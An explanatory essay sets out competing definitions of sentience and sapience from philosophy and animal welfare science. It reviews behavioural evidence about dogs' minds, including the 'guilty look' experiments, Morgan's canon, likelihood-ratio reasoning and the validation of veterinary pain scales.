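# Sentience and Sapience in Animal Minds: The Definitions and the Evidence from Dogs

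## What do "sentience" and "sapience" mean?

Sentience is the capacity to feel, and sapience is the capacity to think, understand and act for reasons. A dog that yelps when a door closes on its paw gives some evidence of sentience, and a dog that works out a new way round a closed door gives some evidence of sapience. How good the evidence is depends partly on what the words mean, and philosophers, biologists and animal welfare scientists use both in several incompatible ways. Dogs make a useful test case because few scientists now doubt that mammals can feel, but how much dogs understand remains in dispute.

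### Ordinary use

"Sentience" comes from the Latin *sentire*, to feel. *The Matter of Non-Avian Reptile Sentience, and Why It “Matters” to Them* (2020), a review of the case for feeling in reptiles, dates the word's entry into English to about 1603, when it meant feeling in contrast to reason. The review compares three dictionary definitions: the ability to experience feelings, responsiveness to or consciousness of sense impressions, and the ability to use the senses and respond to stimuli. The first requires an animal to feel something, while the third, the loosest, requires only that it react, so even an automatic door with a motion sensor comes close to meeting it.

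Science fiction writers have given "sentience" a different meaning. As the novelist Judith Tarr explains in Reactor's *Sentience, Sapience, and Animal Intelligence* (2026), *Star Trek* uses the word for intelligence and self-awareness. In a 1989 episode, "The Measure of a Man", a scientist wants to dismantle the android Data and copy him, and a hearing has to settle whether Data is a person or property. The scientist gives intelligence, self-awareness and consciousness as the criteria of sentience. Data also owns a cat, Spot, and in a poem addressed to her he regrets that "you are not sentient, Spot, and do not comprehend". Spot is obviously sentient by Merriam-Webster's definition, "capable of sensing or feeling", so Data is denying her sapience. When a welfare scientist calls an animal sentient, meaning that it can feel pain, a reader who learned the word from fiction will think the claim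 is about intelligence.

### Feigl's three problems

The philosopher Herbert Feigl divides the mind-body problem, the question of how mental life relates to the physical body, into problems of sentience, sapience and selfhood. He does this in a new postscript to his 1958 essay, reissued in *The "Mental" and the "Physical"* (Feigl, 1967).

For Feigl, sentience means having "raw feels", such as what red looks like or what grief feels like. He recalls asking Albert Einstein in 1954 whether a perfect physical description of the universe would leave these out. Einstein answered that without this "internal illumination" the world would be nothing but a pile of dirt. Feigl equates sapience with intentionality, the philosophers' term for the way a thought is about something. A belief that the bone is under the sofa is about the bone, and it can be false. Selfhood covers the unity of consciousness,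 which makes many experiences the experiences of one subject, and the identity of the self, which makes that subject the same one today as yesterday.

Feigl's 1958 essay already contains the point that sentience and sapience need not occur together. Ants and bees behave in intricate and purposeful ways, yet Feigl thought people rightly hesitate to credit them with experience much like their own. He was even less inclined to attribute experience to electronic machines that proved theorems and played games. He mentions dogs in passing, along with pigeons, rats and cats, as laboratory animals that differ individually in how fast and how much they learn. He did not think learning was enough for mind in the full sense. If "mind" means reflective thought, which combines feeling, learning, free choice, inventiveness, symbolic reference and the ability to formulate rules, then he held that only humans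 have minds. This definition all but excludes other animals from the start, because they must meet every condition and almost certainly cannot formulate rules.

Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, defines the three terms more plainly in the Freethink interview *If we want artificial “superintelligence,” it may need to feel pain*. Sentience is raw experience of the present moment, including bodily sensations and emotions. Sapience is the ability to reflect on those experiences, as when someone thinks that a pain was the worst of their life. Selfhood is awareness of oneself as a being with a past and a future.

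This is easy to remember, but it changes Feigl's scheme. A dog that believes there is food in the bowl has a thought about something, which is enough for intentionality. For Birch's sapience, the dog would also need to think about its own hunger. The meaning of selfhood changes just as much, because Feigl wanted to know what a self is, while Birch is describing a creature's awareness of being one. Experiments with dogs can provide evidence about that awareness, but it is hard to see how they could settle what a self is.

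### The parrot and the observer

Wilfrid Sellars, for a time Feigl's colleague at Minnesota, held a much stricter view of thought, and the American philosopher Robert Brandom has built on it. In *The Centrality of Sellars's Two-Ply Account of Observation*, Brandom distinguishes two abilities a person uses in reporting that something is red.

The first is an ability to respond reliably and differently to different things. It is very common. A lump of iron has it, because it rusts in some surroundings and not in others, and so does a thermostat. Someone could train a parrot to say "That's red" when red things are present. Brandom supposes for the sake of argument that the parrot says this exactly when a human observer would, so the two are alike in this ability.

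The second ability is to apply a concept. For Sellars, grasping a concept is mastering the use of a word, and using a word means taking a position in what he called the game of giving and asking for reasons. The observer who says "That's red" has committed herself to the claims that the thing is coloured and that it is not green. If she had known only that it was scarlet, she could have concluded that it was red. Other people may ask how she knows, and she is obliged to answer. The parrot draws no such conclusions, so its words mean nothing to it, though a listener can learn something from them, as one learns the temperature from a thermometer. Brandom considers this difference between the parrot and the person to be the difference between sentience and sapience. In later lectures, Brandom (2018) states more generally that a thing's role in reasoning gives it meaning, in the sense that matters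 for sapience.

A story from Sellars illustrates the second ability. John works in a tie shop and can tell green ties from blue. After the shop installs electric lights, he finds that some ties he calls green turn out to be blue in daylight. He learns to say "It looks green" instead. He still has the same tendency to call the tie green, but he no longer endorses the claim it prompts. The parrot has only the tendency to respond, so it has no endorsement to withhold.

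It follows that nobody can have just one concept. "Red" gets its content from its links to "coloured", "scarlet" and "green", so a creature whose vocabulary was only labels would have no concepts. A dog that fetches toys by name would find this standard hard to meet.

Brandom reserves genuine observational belief for those who apply concepts, and by that standard people claim too much about dogs every day. When a dog hears a car and runs to the door, for example, its owner may say that it believes its master is home. To have the concepts *master* and *home*, the dog would need to grasp what follows from them, such as that a master is a person, or that a man's home is still his home while he is at work. Running to the door doesn't show that it grasps any of this. Explanations of the behavior range from the simplest, that the dog has linked the sound of a car with one person's arrival, to the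 richest, that it has a thought with the same parts as the sentence people use to report it.

The main dispute is whether sapience requires language. Critics of this requirement argue that it confuses having a concept with one way of expressing it. The philosopher Elizabeth Camp has proposed a less demanding test, on which concepts are representations that a thinker can recombine systematically and without outside prompting. Other critics point to crows and amazon parrots that have solved relational matching tasks, in which the animal must pair a card showing two identical shapes with another card showing two different but identical shapes. These birds seem to respond to sameness itself. If Sellars and Brandom are right, no experiment could reveal sapience in an animal without language. The looser definition of sapience, which counts believing, inferring, understanding and acting for reasons,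 leaves open whether language is necessary, so researchers can investigate whether animals are sapient.

"Sentience" matters little in this tradition. Brandom notes that, for Sellars's purposes, the difference between a device that responds and an animal that feels is not cognitively essential. That difference matters in ethics, so Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, proposed two criteria for judging the moral status of artificial minds: sentience, the capacity for felt experience such as pain, and sapience, a set of higher capacities that includes self-awareness and responsiveness to reasons.

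### Broad and narrow sentience

People who study animals disagree mainly over how much feeling the word "sentience" implies. Browning and Birch (2022), in *Animal sentience*, distinguish a broad sense from a narrow one. In the broad sense, a sentient animal has phenomenal consciousness, which is subjective experience of any kind. There is something it is like to be that animal, at least when it is awake. In the narrow sense, it must also have experiences with valence, meaning that they feel good or bad, such as pain, boredom, warmth and joy.

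An experience can have valence in some parts and not in others. Pain normally combines a sensation of injury somewhere in the body with an unpleasant feeling, and the unpleasant feeling is what makes it bad. A creature that saw colours and heard sounds but never liked or disliked anything would be sentient only in the broad sense. No known animal clearly fits that description, which may be why so many writers switch between the two senses. Debates about animal welfare law usually concern the narrow sense. Britain's Animal Welfare Act 2006, for instance, lets the government extend protection to invertebrates on scientific evidence that they can experience "pain or suffering".

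In welfare science, *Welfare-aligned Sentience* (Mellor, 2019) defines sentience as the capacity to consciously perceive sensations, feelings or emotions that matter to the animal. An experience matters if it has valence, meaning that it feels good or bad. On this account, seeing and sensing where one's limbs are are neutral experiences unless something goes wrong with them. Mellor divides negative experiences into those that drive an animal to correct a disturbance in its body, such as thirst, hunger, pain and breathlessness, and those that reflect how it perceives its circumstances, such as loneliness, boredom, frustration and fear.

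Because this definition requires consciousness, an animal is not sentient until it becomes conscious. Mellor places the first signs of consciousness supported by the cerebral cortex in puppies between several days and some weeks after birth, once connections have formed between the cortex and the lower parts of the brain. It is unclear whether a more basic form of consciousness exists earlier, so a newborn puppy may squirm and suckle for a while before it is sentient.

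Donald Broom, another welfare scientist, defines sentience much more broadly. *Near and Dear?* (2024), a paper on whether welfare concepts suit species remote from humans, quotes his definition in full. Broom defines sentience as the capacity to have feelings, but he includes several other abilities in it: judging how others behave, remembering one's own actions and their consequences, weighing risks against benefits, and having some degree of awareness. Other authors call much of that list sapience, and memory for one's own actions is close to selfhood. An experiment showing that dogs remember what they did would therefore count towards sentience under Broom's definition, but under Browning and Birch's it would leave open whether dogs have feelings.

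### Reacting without feeling

Any definition of sentience that mentions feeling has to distinguish it from reaction. Nociception is the detection of harmful stimuli by the nervous system, and it can occur without felt pain. For example, someone who touches a hot pan pulls their hand back by reflex before they feel pain. Simpler organisms avoid damage without any nerves. Browning and Birch use the philosopher Matthias Michel's example of the paramecium, a single-celled organism. If it meets acetic acid or a strong salt solution, it backs away and swims off in another direction, or discharges small defensive threads. Behaviour like this would suggest pain in a human, but hardly anyone believes that the paramecium is in pain.

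Some authors call even bacteria and plants sentient. *De-anthropomorphizing the mind* (Dodig-Crnkovic, 2026) defines sentience as the capacity for valenced responses, which favour beneficial conditions over harmful ones. By this definition, all living things are sentient to some degree. Bacteria qualify because they swim towards nutrients and away from toxins, and plants because they grow towards light. Birds and mammals, which have emotions and social bonds, are more sentient.

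The definition refers to "meaningful experiences of preference", but Dodig-Crnkovic adds that at the basic levels of life such terms describe how an organism regulates its functions and do not imply conscious experience. A table in the same paper lists bacteria as having no subjective experience, yet they count as sentient under this definition. This use of the word marks a real continuity between simple and complex organisms, but calling an animal sentient in this sense does not establish whether it suffers.

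Even an animal with a large brain may be in a good or bad state without feeling it. Browning and Birch report the biologist Marian Dawkins's objection that welfare scientists who find evidence of an emotional state immediately assume that the animal consciously experiences it. Studies of people suggest that some emotional processing is unconscious, so this assumption needs an argument. Dawkins would rather define welfare without mentioning sentience. Her objection applies to dogs as much as to fish, though the anatomy dogs share with humans as mammals makes the assumption easier to justify.

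The definitions sort five familiar cases as follows. "Open" means that the answer depends on evidence or on a further dispute about the definition.

| Definition | Thermostat | Bacterium | Parrot that says "red" | Dog | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience: responding to stimuli (loosest dictionary sense) | Arguably | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sentience: valenced response in a living thing (Dodig-Crnkovic) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
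| Sentience: any subjective experience (Browning and Birch, broad sense) | No | Implausible | Very likely | Very likely | Yes |
| Sentience: experience that feels good or bad (Browning and Birch, narrow sense; Mellor) | No | Implausible | Very likely | Very likely | Yes |
| Sentience: feeling together with memory, social evaluation and risk assessment (Broom) | No | No | Likely | Likely | Yes |
| Sapience: thoughts about things (Feigl) | No | No | Open | Open | Yes |
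| Sapience: reflection on one's own experience (Birch) | No | No | Open | Open | Yes |
| Sapience: a role in giving and asking for reasons (Brandom) | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Selfhood: awareness of one's own past and future (Birch) | No | No | Open | Open | Yes |

The definitions of sentience disagree about whether a bacterium is sentient, but a dog meets all of them. Whether a dog is sapient depends on the definition of sapience. Under some definitions the question is open, while those that require language exclude dogs before any dog has been tested.

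### Where four capacities fall

People who ask about a dog's mind usually want to know whether the dog understands itself, has preferences, forms relationships and makes decisions. These questions are more specific than whether the dog is sentient or sapient.

Self-understanding belongs mostly with selfhood, but some forms of it are more demanding than others. A dog may recognize that its own body is in the way of something it wants. That dog may or may not also think of itself as the same animal that went to the beach last week, which is a more demanding form of self-understanding.

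Decision-making often doesn't involve sapience, even though it looks like the clearest case of it. Associative learning links two events, or an action and its result, through repeated pairing. A dog that turns left because turning left has led to food twenty times before has not considered either path. A dog acts for a reason only if its choice depends on what it believes about the paths, so that it would choose differently if it learned that someone had moved the food. The two dogs are hard to tell apart by watching them because they usually behave the same way.

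Preference doesn't fit neatly under either sentience or sapience, because the word covers at least three things. A dog that prefers chicken to biscuit may enjoy chicken more, which is a matter of valence. It may simply take the chicken whenever both are in front of it, which is a matter of behaviour, and in that sense bacteria have preferences too. Or it may choose one thing because of what it expects to follow. People often have one kind of preference without another. A patient may choose a bitter medicine over a sweet drink because he expects it to help, yet dislike every mouthful. A record of what a dog picks does not by itself show which kind of preference the dog has.

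Attachment, a lasting bond to a particular individual who serves as a source of safety, is mixed in another way. Part of it is plainly feeling. Mellor counts loneliness among the negative experiences, and Dodig-Crnkovic lists social bonds under sentience for birds and mammals. But attachment also requires the dog to tell one person from everyone else, remember them through an absence and expect something of them on their return. Some of this could rest on a familiar smell that the dog has learned to link with food and comfort. None of it requires the concept of a friend, and a dog without that concept could still be miserable when that person leaves the house.

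## How can behaviour show that an animal feels, chooses or understands?

A researcher can record how long a dog whines after its owner leaves the house, but not how the dog feels. To study loneliness in dogs, she needs an operational definition, which states beforehand what will count as evidence that a dog is lonely. For instance, she might count whining for more than two of the dog's first ten minutes alone.

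If distress is defined by how long a dog whines, two observers with stopwatches will agree on which dogs are distressed, and another laboratory can repeat the test. But the definition does not establish that whining reflects misery. It would count a dog that whines because whining has brought people back before, and miss one that lies silent and miserable by the door.

Yeates (2022), in *Ascribing Sentience*, points out that there is no gold standard against which to check a test for sentience. Doctors can compare a new blood test with a better one to find its sensitivity, the share of real cases it catches, and its specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly clears. The scientists who reviewed the evidence on octopuses and crabs for the British government defended their criteria by noting that laboratory rats would meet all of them and jellyfish would not convincingly meet any.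 Yeates objects that this cannot validate the criteria, because which animals are sentient is the question the criteria are meant to answer.

Most researchers who study feelings in animals assume that animals have them. Proctor, Carder and Cornish (2013), in *Searching for Animal Sentience*, reviewed 2,562 papers that referred to emotions and other subjective states in animals. None of the papers had studying sentience as its main purpose, and only five had it as a secondary one. Most of the research was done for human benefit, such as developing drugs. Researchers who measure pain in rats to test a drug assume that rats feel pain, so the number of papers on animal pain doesn't show how often anyone has tested whether animals feel it.

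### From reflex to new problems

Behaviour is better evidence of a capacity when an animal without that capacity would be unlikely to behave that way. Reflexes are therefore weak evidence. A dog that jerks its paw off a hot pavement shows nociception and little more.

Fixed rules can produce behaviour that looks like judgement. Parasitoid wasps lay their eggs in host insects such as caterpillars or aphids, and each wasp must at some point leave a patch of hosts to look for a better one. *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?* (Brown and Birch, 2025) reports that in some species the chance that a wasp leaves depends on how many hosts it has met in the patch. Natural selection has shaped a rule that works well on average, and the wasp can follow it without feeling that any patch is good or bad.

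Learned association adds some evidence, because it shows that the animal's past affects what it does. A dog that cowers at the vet's door has kept some trace of earlier visits. But very simple animals learn too. The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons, can learn associations through taste, smell and temperature.

An animal makes a motivational trade-off when it weighs one need against another, which requires more than reacting to each in turn. In one experiment that Brown and Birch describe, Balasko and Cabanac made thirsty rats cross a tunnel to reach a sweetened drink, and varied the temperature of the tunnel and the sweetness of the drink. The rats drank more as the tunnel got warmer and as the drink got sweeter. These changes were smooth enough to predict how much a rat would drink at a new combination of temperature and sweetness. Cabanac proposed that the rats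 compared cold with sweetness on a common scale of pleasant and unpleasant feeling.

Bumblebees make a similar choice from memory. Gibbons and colleagues let them choose between a hot feeder with rich sugar water and a cooler feeder with a weaker solution. When the hot feeder's solution was much richer, most bees put up with the heat. They chose where to land before they could feel the heat or taste the sugar, so a reflex cannot explain the choice.

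The nematode also complicates the use of trade-offs as evidence of feeling. It will cross a harmful chemical barrier to reach the smell of food, more readily when the smell is stronger or it is hungry. In some cases three neurons are enough for the decision: two detect the competing chemicals and the third adds up their signals. Brown and Birch conclude that a trade-off is better evidence of feeling if the animal draws on memory and several senses, and represents things in the world around it instead of just responding to the chemicals that touch it. Even then, the animal might be following habits shaped by an unconscious reward signal. Pain can also make it harder to weigh options, since it captures attention and makes people worse at simple tasks such as telling high tones from low ones.

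Solving a new problem without trial and error is evidence of understanding. Suppose a dog has always reached the garden through the kitchen. One day it finds the kitchen door shut and goes straight through the garage, a route it has never taken to the garden. Nobody has rewarded it for taking that route, so past reward for the same action can't explain the choice. The richest explanation is that the dog combined two things it knew about the house. The simplest is that it learned from many other shut doors to try the next opening. This is hard to rule out because owners rarely know everything their dog has practised.

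This kind of success is evidence of sapience, but it adds little to the case that the dog feels anything. Dawkins (2026) points out in *Who is Conscious?* that computers can already integrate information, monitor themselves and handle motivational trade-offs.

The table pairs each capacity with its standard tests. Researchers have used some of them only on other species.

| Capacity | Test | What the researcher does and records |
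|---|---|---|
| Feeling good or bad | Judgement bias | Teaches the animal that one bowl position means food and another means none, then times its approach to a position in between |
| Feeling good or bad | Painkiller choice | Offers an injured animal a place with a painkiller and a place without one |
| Feeling good or bad | Motivational trade-off | Varies a reward and a discomfort separately and records what the animal accepts |
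| Conscious perception | Backward masking | Shows a picture, covers it at once with another, and compares the response with the response to an uncovered picture |
| Conscious perception | Trace conditioning | Leaves a gap between a signal and the event it predicts, and checks whether the animal learns the link |
| Self-recognition | Mirror test | Puts a mark where the animal can see it only in a mirror, and watches whether it investigates the mark |
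| Self-recognition | Own-scent test | Compares how long a dog sniffs its own scent with how long it sniffs an altered version |
| Body awareness | Body as obstacle | Asks a dog to hand over an object fixed to the mat it is standing on |
| Metacognition | Information seeking | Varies whether a dog saw where the food went, and records whether it checks before choosing |
| Memory for own actions | Surprise repetition | Asks a dog without warning to repeat what it has just done |
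| Preference | Two-way choice | Offers two options repeatedly, swapping sides |
| Preference | Price test | Raises the effort an option costs until the dog gives up |
| Attachment | Strange Situation | Separates and reunites dog and owner in an unfamiliar room, with a stranger for comparison |
| Reasoning | Outcome devaluation | Makes a reward less attractive after training, and checks whether the dog still works for it |
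| Reasoning | Inference by exclusion | Shows that one of two containers is empty, and records which one the dog picks |
| Reasoning | Detour | Puts a new barrier between the dog and food, and records its first route |
| Understanding minds | Guesser and knower | Has two people point to different containers when only one of them saw where the food went |
| Understanding words | Fetching by name | Asks for a named object among others while the dog cannot see the speaker |
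| Understanding words | New name | Asks for an unfamiliar name when only one object is unfamiliar |

### Dawkins's objection

During a firework display, a dog trembles, pants and hides under the bed, and its heart races. Dawkins (2017), in *Animal welfare with and without consciousness*, accepts that behaviour like this can reveal an emotional state, meaning that the brain and body have prepared for danger, but she says it does not yet show that the animal feels afraid.

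She starts from the fact that people can often do the same thing with or without awareness. They usually breathe unconsciously but can take conscious control. A pianist learns a piece with great attention and later plays it automatically. Emotional reactions can also bypass awareness, since people respond differently to happy and angry faces even when they do not know they have seen a face. If a dog behaves like a frightened person, it may be consciously afraid or it may be reacting without awareness, as people sometimes do, and its behaviour alone does not show which.

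Words like "fear" make it easy to confuse detecting a threat with feeling afraid. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux used to call the brain circuits that detect threats the "fear system". Dawkins quotes LeDoux's later admission that this was a mistake, because readers naturally assumed that the system's function was to produce feelings of fear.

Dogs, rats and people share much of their anatomy as mammals, but this alone does not guarantee that the same behaviour has the same cause in each. Monkeys and people process what a taste is in one part of the cortex and how pleasant it is in another. In rodents the two are not clearly separate, so a rat and a person may learn the same thing about a taste through different circuits.

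Dawkins does not deny that animals are conscious. She compares her role to a devil's advocate's and argues that questioning the evidence for animal consciousness strengthens the case if the evidence survives. Her alternative definition of welfare is based on an animal's health and whether it has what it wants.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that emotions can be unconscious. A person who reacts to a face without noticing it is unaware of the cause, but may still feel a slight change of mood. Brown and Birch note that researchers dispute whether unconscious emotions are possible. The objection still holds against treating a racing heart as proof of fear, because the same response can sometimes occur unconsciously.

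### Separating conscious from unconscious processing

One way to distinguish conscious from unconscious perception is backward masking. An experimenter shows a picture and immediately follows it with a second one, which keeps the viewer from consciously seeing the first. The brain still processes the first picture to some extent, so the experimenter can compare how people respond to pictures they consciously see and pictures they don't. Browning and Birch report that Ben-Haim and colleagues used this method in 2021 to separate two types of visual processing in macaques, which cannot describe what they see.

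Birch has proposed a broader strategy, based on the hypothesis that conscious perception makes a group of abilities easier. One is trace conditioning, which is learning to link two events separated by a gap, such as a tone and a puff of air to the eye a second later. In people, researchers have long associated this kind of learning with awareness of the tone. Another may be rapid reversal learning, in which an animal quickly switches its choice when the rewarded and unrewarded options change places. Trace conditioning alone is weak evidence, because honeybees show it with smells. But if an animal had many of these abilities, and one kind of processing supported all of them, that processing would be a good candidate for conscious perception in that species.

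These methods answer Dawkins better for seeing and hearing than for feeling. Browning and Birch say there is no equivalent of backward masking for emotion. A version of backward masking for dogs could therefore show that a dog consciously sees its owner leave without showing that it minds.

### Presuming consciousness

The philosopher Kristin Andrews would change the starting assumption. Researchers usually look for markers, which are behavioural or bodily signs that make a capacity more probable, and conclude that an animal is probably conscious if it has enough of them. In *All Animals are Conscious*, Andrews (2022) argues that this method all but guarantees a positive answer for any animal they choose to study, including sponges.

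Andrews's main case is the nematode worm. The criteria in the British review of octopuses and crabs include nociceptors, brain regions that integrate information, responses to painkillers and sophisticated associative learning. Andrews argues that the worm meets these four, which by the review's own rules would be "substantial evidence" of sentience (summarised in Quaid, 2025, *What If We Assumed That All Animals Are Conscious?*). In *New paper in Mind & Language*, she describes three possible responses: accept that the worm is conscious, reject those particular markers, or stop using markers to decide which animals are conscious. She chooses the third, arguing that scientists should presume that all animals are conscious and study how they are conscious, in the hope of building a theory that can later determine which ones really are.

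*Everything and nothing is conscious* (2026) distinguishes the assumption that best fits the evidence from the one that best helps research. A scientist can adopt Andrews's presumption because it helps research, without believing it. The presumption is easy to accept for dogs, since few people doubt that they are conscious. But it doesn't answer Dawkins's objection, because a conscious animal may still do a great deal unconsciously, as people do. Someone who accepts that dogs have experiences still has to find out whether a particular dog is frightened, bored or sorry.

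### Morgan's canon

Comparative psychologists have traditionally followed a rule that the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan laid down in 1894. Morgan's canon, as it is now known, says that nobody should explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain it. Morgan's fox terrier, Tony, could open the garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched him put his head through the railings in various places, happen to lift the latch, and gradually come to do it at once. A visitor who had not seen this might have thought that Tony understood latches, which is the kind of inference Morgan wanted the rule to prevent.

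Morgan's rule is a sensible check on the claims of enthusiastic owners, but scientists go wrong when they apply it automatically. In Tony's case, Morgan relied on knowing how the dog had learned, and a preference for explanations that use lower mental faculties would have been a poor substitute for that knowledge. It is also often unclear which explanation is simpler. Explaining a dog's behaviour by forty separate associations avoids a higher faculty, but it may need more assumptions than explaining it by a single belief about where the food is. The primatologist Frans de Waal has argued that when related species behave alike, one shared mental process may be a simpler explanation than two different ones.

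A scientist who always picks the lower explanation will seldom overestimate a dog's mind but will often underestimate it. The philosopher Elliott Sober counts both as errors and would avoid default commitments, and Mike Dacey, another philosopher, holds that no hypothesis should be the default. Morgan himself later added that his canon allows a higher explanation when there is independent evidence that the animal has the higher faculty.

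### The guilty look

Many owners believe their dog knows when it has done wrong. They come home, the dog looks away, drops its tail and slinks off, and then they find the chewed shoe. The richest explanation is that the dog remembers the deed, knows it broke a rule and feels bad about it, while the simplest is that it has noticed its owner is angry.

At home the two explanations are hard to tell apart because owners usually scold dogs that have misbehaved. Alexandra Horowitz, who studies dog cognition, separated them in a 2009 experiment with 14 dogs. Each owner told the dog not to eat a treat and left the room. The dog then either ate the treat or had no chance to, because the experimenter took the treat away. Horowitz also varied what the owners believed had happened, so some of them scolded dogs that had obeyed and others warmly greeted dogs that had eaten the treat.

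Dogs showed more of the "guilty look" when their owners scolded them, whether or not they had eaten the treat, and scolding had the strongest effect on dogs that had not eaten it. Ostojić, Tkalčić and Clayton (2015), in *Are owners' reports of their dogs’ ‘guilty look’ influenced...?*, suggest that a dog that has eaten the food may expect a scolding, while an innocent dog is surprised and reacts with more fear.

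Owners also claim that dogs look guilty even before anyone has scolded them. Hecht and two colleagues tested this in 2012 and found that owners could not tell from the dog's behaviour alone whether it had eaten. Ostojić and colleagues then tested 96 dogs without any scolding. They varied whether the dog ate the food and whether food was there when the owner came back, since seeing an empty spot might worry a dog. The owners watched their dogs in silence for ten seconds, then judged whether they had eaten the food. They said yes for 26 of the 48 dogs that had eaten it and 26 of the 48 that had not.

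The guilty look is poor evidence of guilt because it does not depend on whether the dog misbehaved. The experiments do not show that dogs never feel guilty. They also do not rule out fear as an explanation for the look, and fear may be just as unpleasant as guilt. Ostojić and colleagues note that the experimenter stayed in the room and sometimes tapped beside the food to draw the dog's attention, which the dog might have taken as permission to eat it. They recommend repeating the experiment with an automated device.

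### How much a pass is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly the owners' verdicts count as evidence. It is the probability of a result if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Owners said "he ate it" for 26 out of 48 guilty dogs and 26 out of 48 innocent ones, so the ratio is 1, and the verdict is no evidence of what the dog did.

The same arithmetic works for capacities. The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a certain dog can reason about routes, which is odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. The dog finds its way round a fence after twenty rewarded practice runs. If 90% of reasoning dogs would pass this test, and 80% of dogs that merely learn by association would pass it too, then:

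- likelihood ratio = 0.90 ÷ 0.80 = 1.125
- new odds = 0.43 × 1.125 ≈ 0.48, which is a probability of about 33%

The pass has moved the estimate by three percentage points. If the dog instead faced a new kind of fence and only its first attempt counted, perhaps 60% of reasoning dogs would pass, but only 10% of simple learners. A pass would then be six times as likely from a reasoning dog as from a simple learner, which would raise the odds that the dog reasons to about 2.6 to 1, a probability of 72%. A pass on the second test is better evidence because simple learners rarely pass it, even though many reasoning dogs would fail it too.

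A researcher can estimate how often simple learners pass a test of reasoning, for instance by simulating one on a computer. Nobody can confidently estimate how often animals without feelings would pass a test of sentience, because that would require a group of animals known to feel nothing. This is why the nematode, which shows several markers of sentience, matters to Andrews's argument. If it feels nothing, those markers have a much lower likelihood ratio than their users suppose.

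### Common faults in dog studies

Even a well-chosen test can mislead if the owner knows the right answer, because dogs watch people closely and may pick up on a glance or a shift of weight. The classic case is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do sums by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse stopped tapping when the questioner made a tiny, unintended movement. Researchers can prevent such cues by blindfolding the owner, or by making sure nobody in the room knows where the food is.

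Small samples are another weakness. The Association for Psychological Science's *Psychological Science Explores the Minds of Dogs* reports that contributors to a 2016 special issue on dog cognition described existing studies as small and underpowered, meaning that they would often miss a real effect. With 24 dogs and a two-way guess, owners have to be right at least 18 times to beat chance by the usual statistical standard. If owners could really tell 65% of the time, a study of that size would detect it only about one time in five. Even the full comparison of 48 dogs with 48 does not rule out a true difference of up to about 20 percentage points.

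The dogs tested are rarely typical. Ostojić and colleagues recruited volunteers in dog parks, dog schools and training clubs, and left out dogs that were aggressive or too timid to move about without their owner. These choices were reasonable, but they favour confident dogs with interested owners. A trained dog may also have learned to wait for a person's signal, which would help it in tests of following gestures but might hinder it when it has to solve a problem alone.

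Replications would expose many of these faults, but they are scarce. Brown and Birch give the same warning about comparative cognition generally, where researchers have not repeated some well-known findings directly or often. The guilty look has been tested more thoroughly than most results on dogs, since three teams have studied it with different designs, though none has yet run the automated version.

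## Do dogs feel?

The evidence that dogs feel is strongest for pain, because researchers can compare dogs with people in anatomy and response to drugs as well as behaviour. For pleasures and moods, the main evidence is a few brain scans and a food-bowl test that has given inconsistent results.

### Pain

DeGrazia (2020), in *Sentience and Consciousness as Bases for Attributing Interests and Moral Status*, lists six kinds of evidence that an animal can feel pain:

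- nociceptors, the nerve endings that respond to damage, or something that works like them
- a central nervous system with a suitable brain
- protecting an injured part of the body, for instance by limping
- learning to avoid whatever caused the injury
- natural opioids, or a return to more normal behaviour after painkillers
- putting up with something harmful to get something it needs, as when a very thirsty rat endures a shock to reach water

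DeGrazia considers the first two necessary and all six together a very strong case. Mammals as a class meet all six, which he calls uncontroversial.

The anatomy of pain bears on whether dogs are sentient in the narrow sense, meaning capable of experiences that feel good or bad. In people, pain depends on two partly separate systems. One carries information about an injury's location and intensity to the somatosensory cortex. The other runs through the anterior cingulate cortex to the frontal lobe, and it registers how unpleasant the injury is and drives the person to respond. Dogs and other mammals share the basic wiring between the thalamus and the cortex on which human pain depends, so dogs have at least the kind of brain circuitry that makes pain unpleasant for people.

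Vets have to judge from behaviour whether a particular dog is in pain. Many use the short form of the Glasgow Composite Measure Pain Scale, which has six parts: vocalisation, attention to the wound, mobility, response to touch, demeanour, and posture. A dog that scores 6 or more out of 24 should get more pain relief. If a dog needs help to walk, the vet leaves out mobility and the threshold is 5 out of 20.

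De Lima, Trindade and colleagues (2024), in *Validation of the Portuguese Version of the Short-Form Glasgow Composite Measure Pain*, tested this scale on 52 dogs, 42 that had surgery and 10 that did not. They filmed each dog before surgery, when its pain seemed worst, an hour after that peak and any extra painkiller, and a day after the anaesthetic. Four trained raters watched the clips in random order and watched them again three weeks later. The dogs wore dressings or surgical clothing from the start, so the raters could not use a bandage to tell which clips came after surgery.

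The raters largely agreed with one another. They scored dogs higher after surgery than before it, and higher than dogs that had not had surgery. An hour after the peak, scores were the same or lower. A day after surgery, they were lower still, but above their starting level. The scale correctly identified 74–83% of the dogs expected to be in pain and 78–87% of those expected not to be.

The researchers had no independent measure of what the dogs felt. They reasonably assumed that a dog fresh from surgery was in pain, but this means they validated the scale as a detector of surgery and recovery rather than of pain itself. One of the four raters had also assessed the dogs in person and may have remembered some of them.

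The effect of painkillers is hard to isolate. The extra treatment included morphine, which can make a dog drowsy, and a drowsy dog may whine less even if its pain hasn't eased. De Lima and colleagues scored sedation separately and withheld the extra dose from heavily sedated dogs. Wounds also hurt less with time. A group of untreated dogs would separate the drug's effect from ordinary recovery, but leaving dogs in pain after surgery is hard to justify. *The Short Form of the Glasgow Composite Measure Pain Scale* (Testa, Reid and colleagues, 2021) found 104 controlled studies that used the scale, of which only 13 had a comparison group with no effective painkiller at the time of scoring.

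Researchers often ask owners to rate pain that lasts months. In *Pilot Clinical Trial to Evaluate In Situ Calcium Phosphate Cement Injection*, a trial in dogs with bone cancer, owners filled in the Canine Brief Pain Inventory, which averages four ratings of the pain's severity and six of how much it interferes with the dog's activities. Owners who know their dog is on a new drug tend to hope for improvement, so a trial that relies on their ratings needs a placebo.

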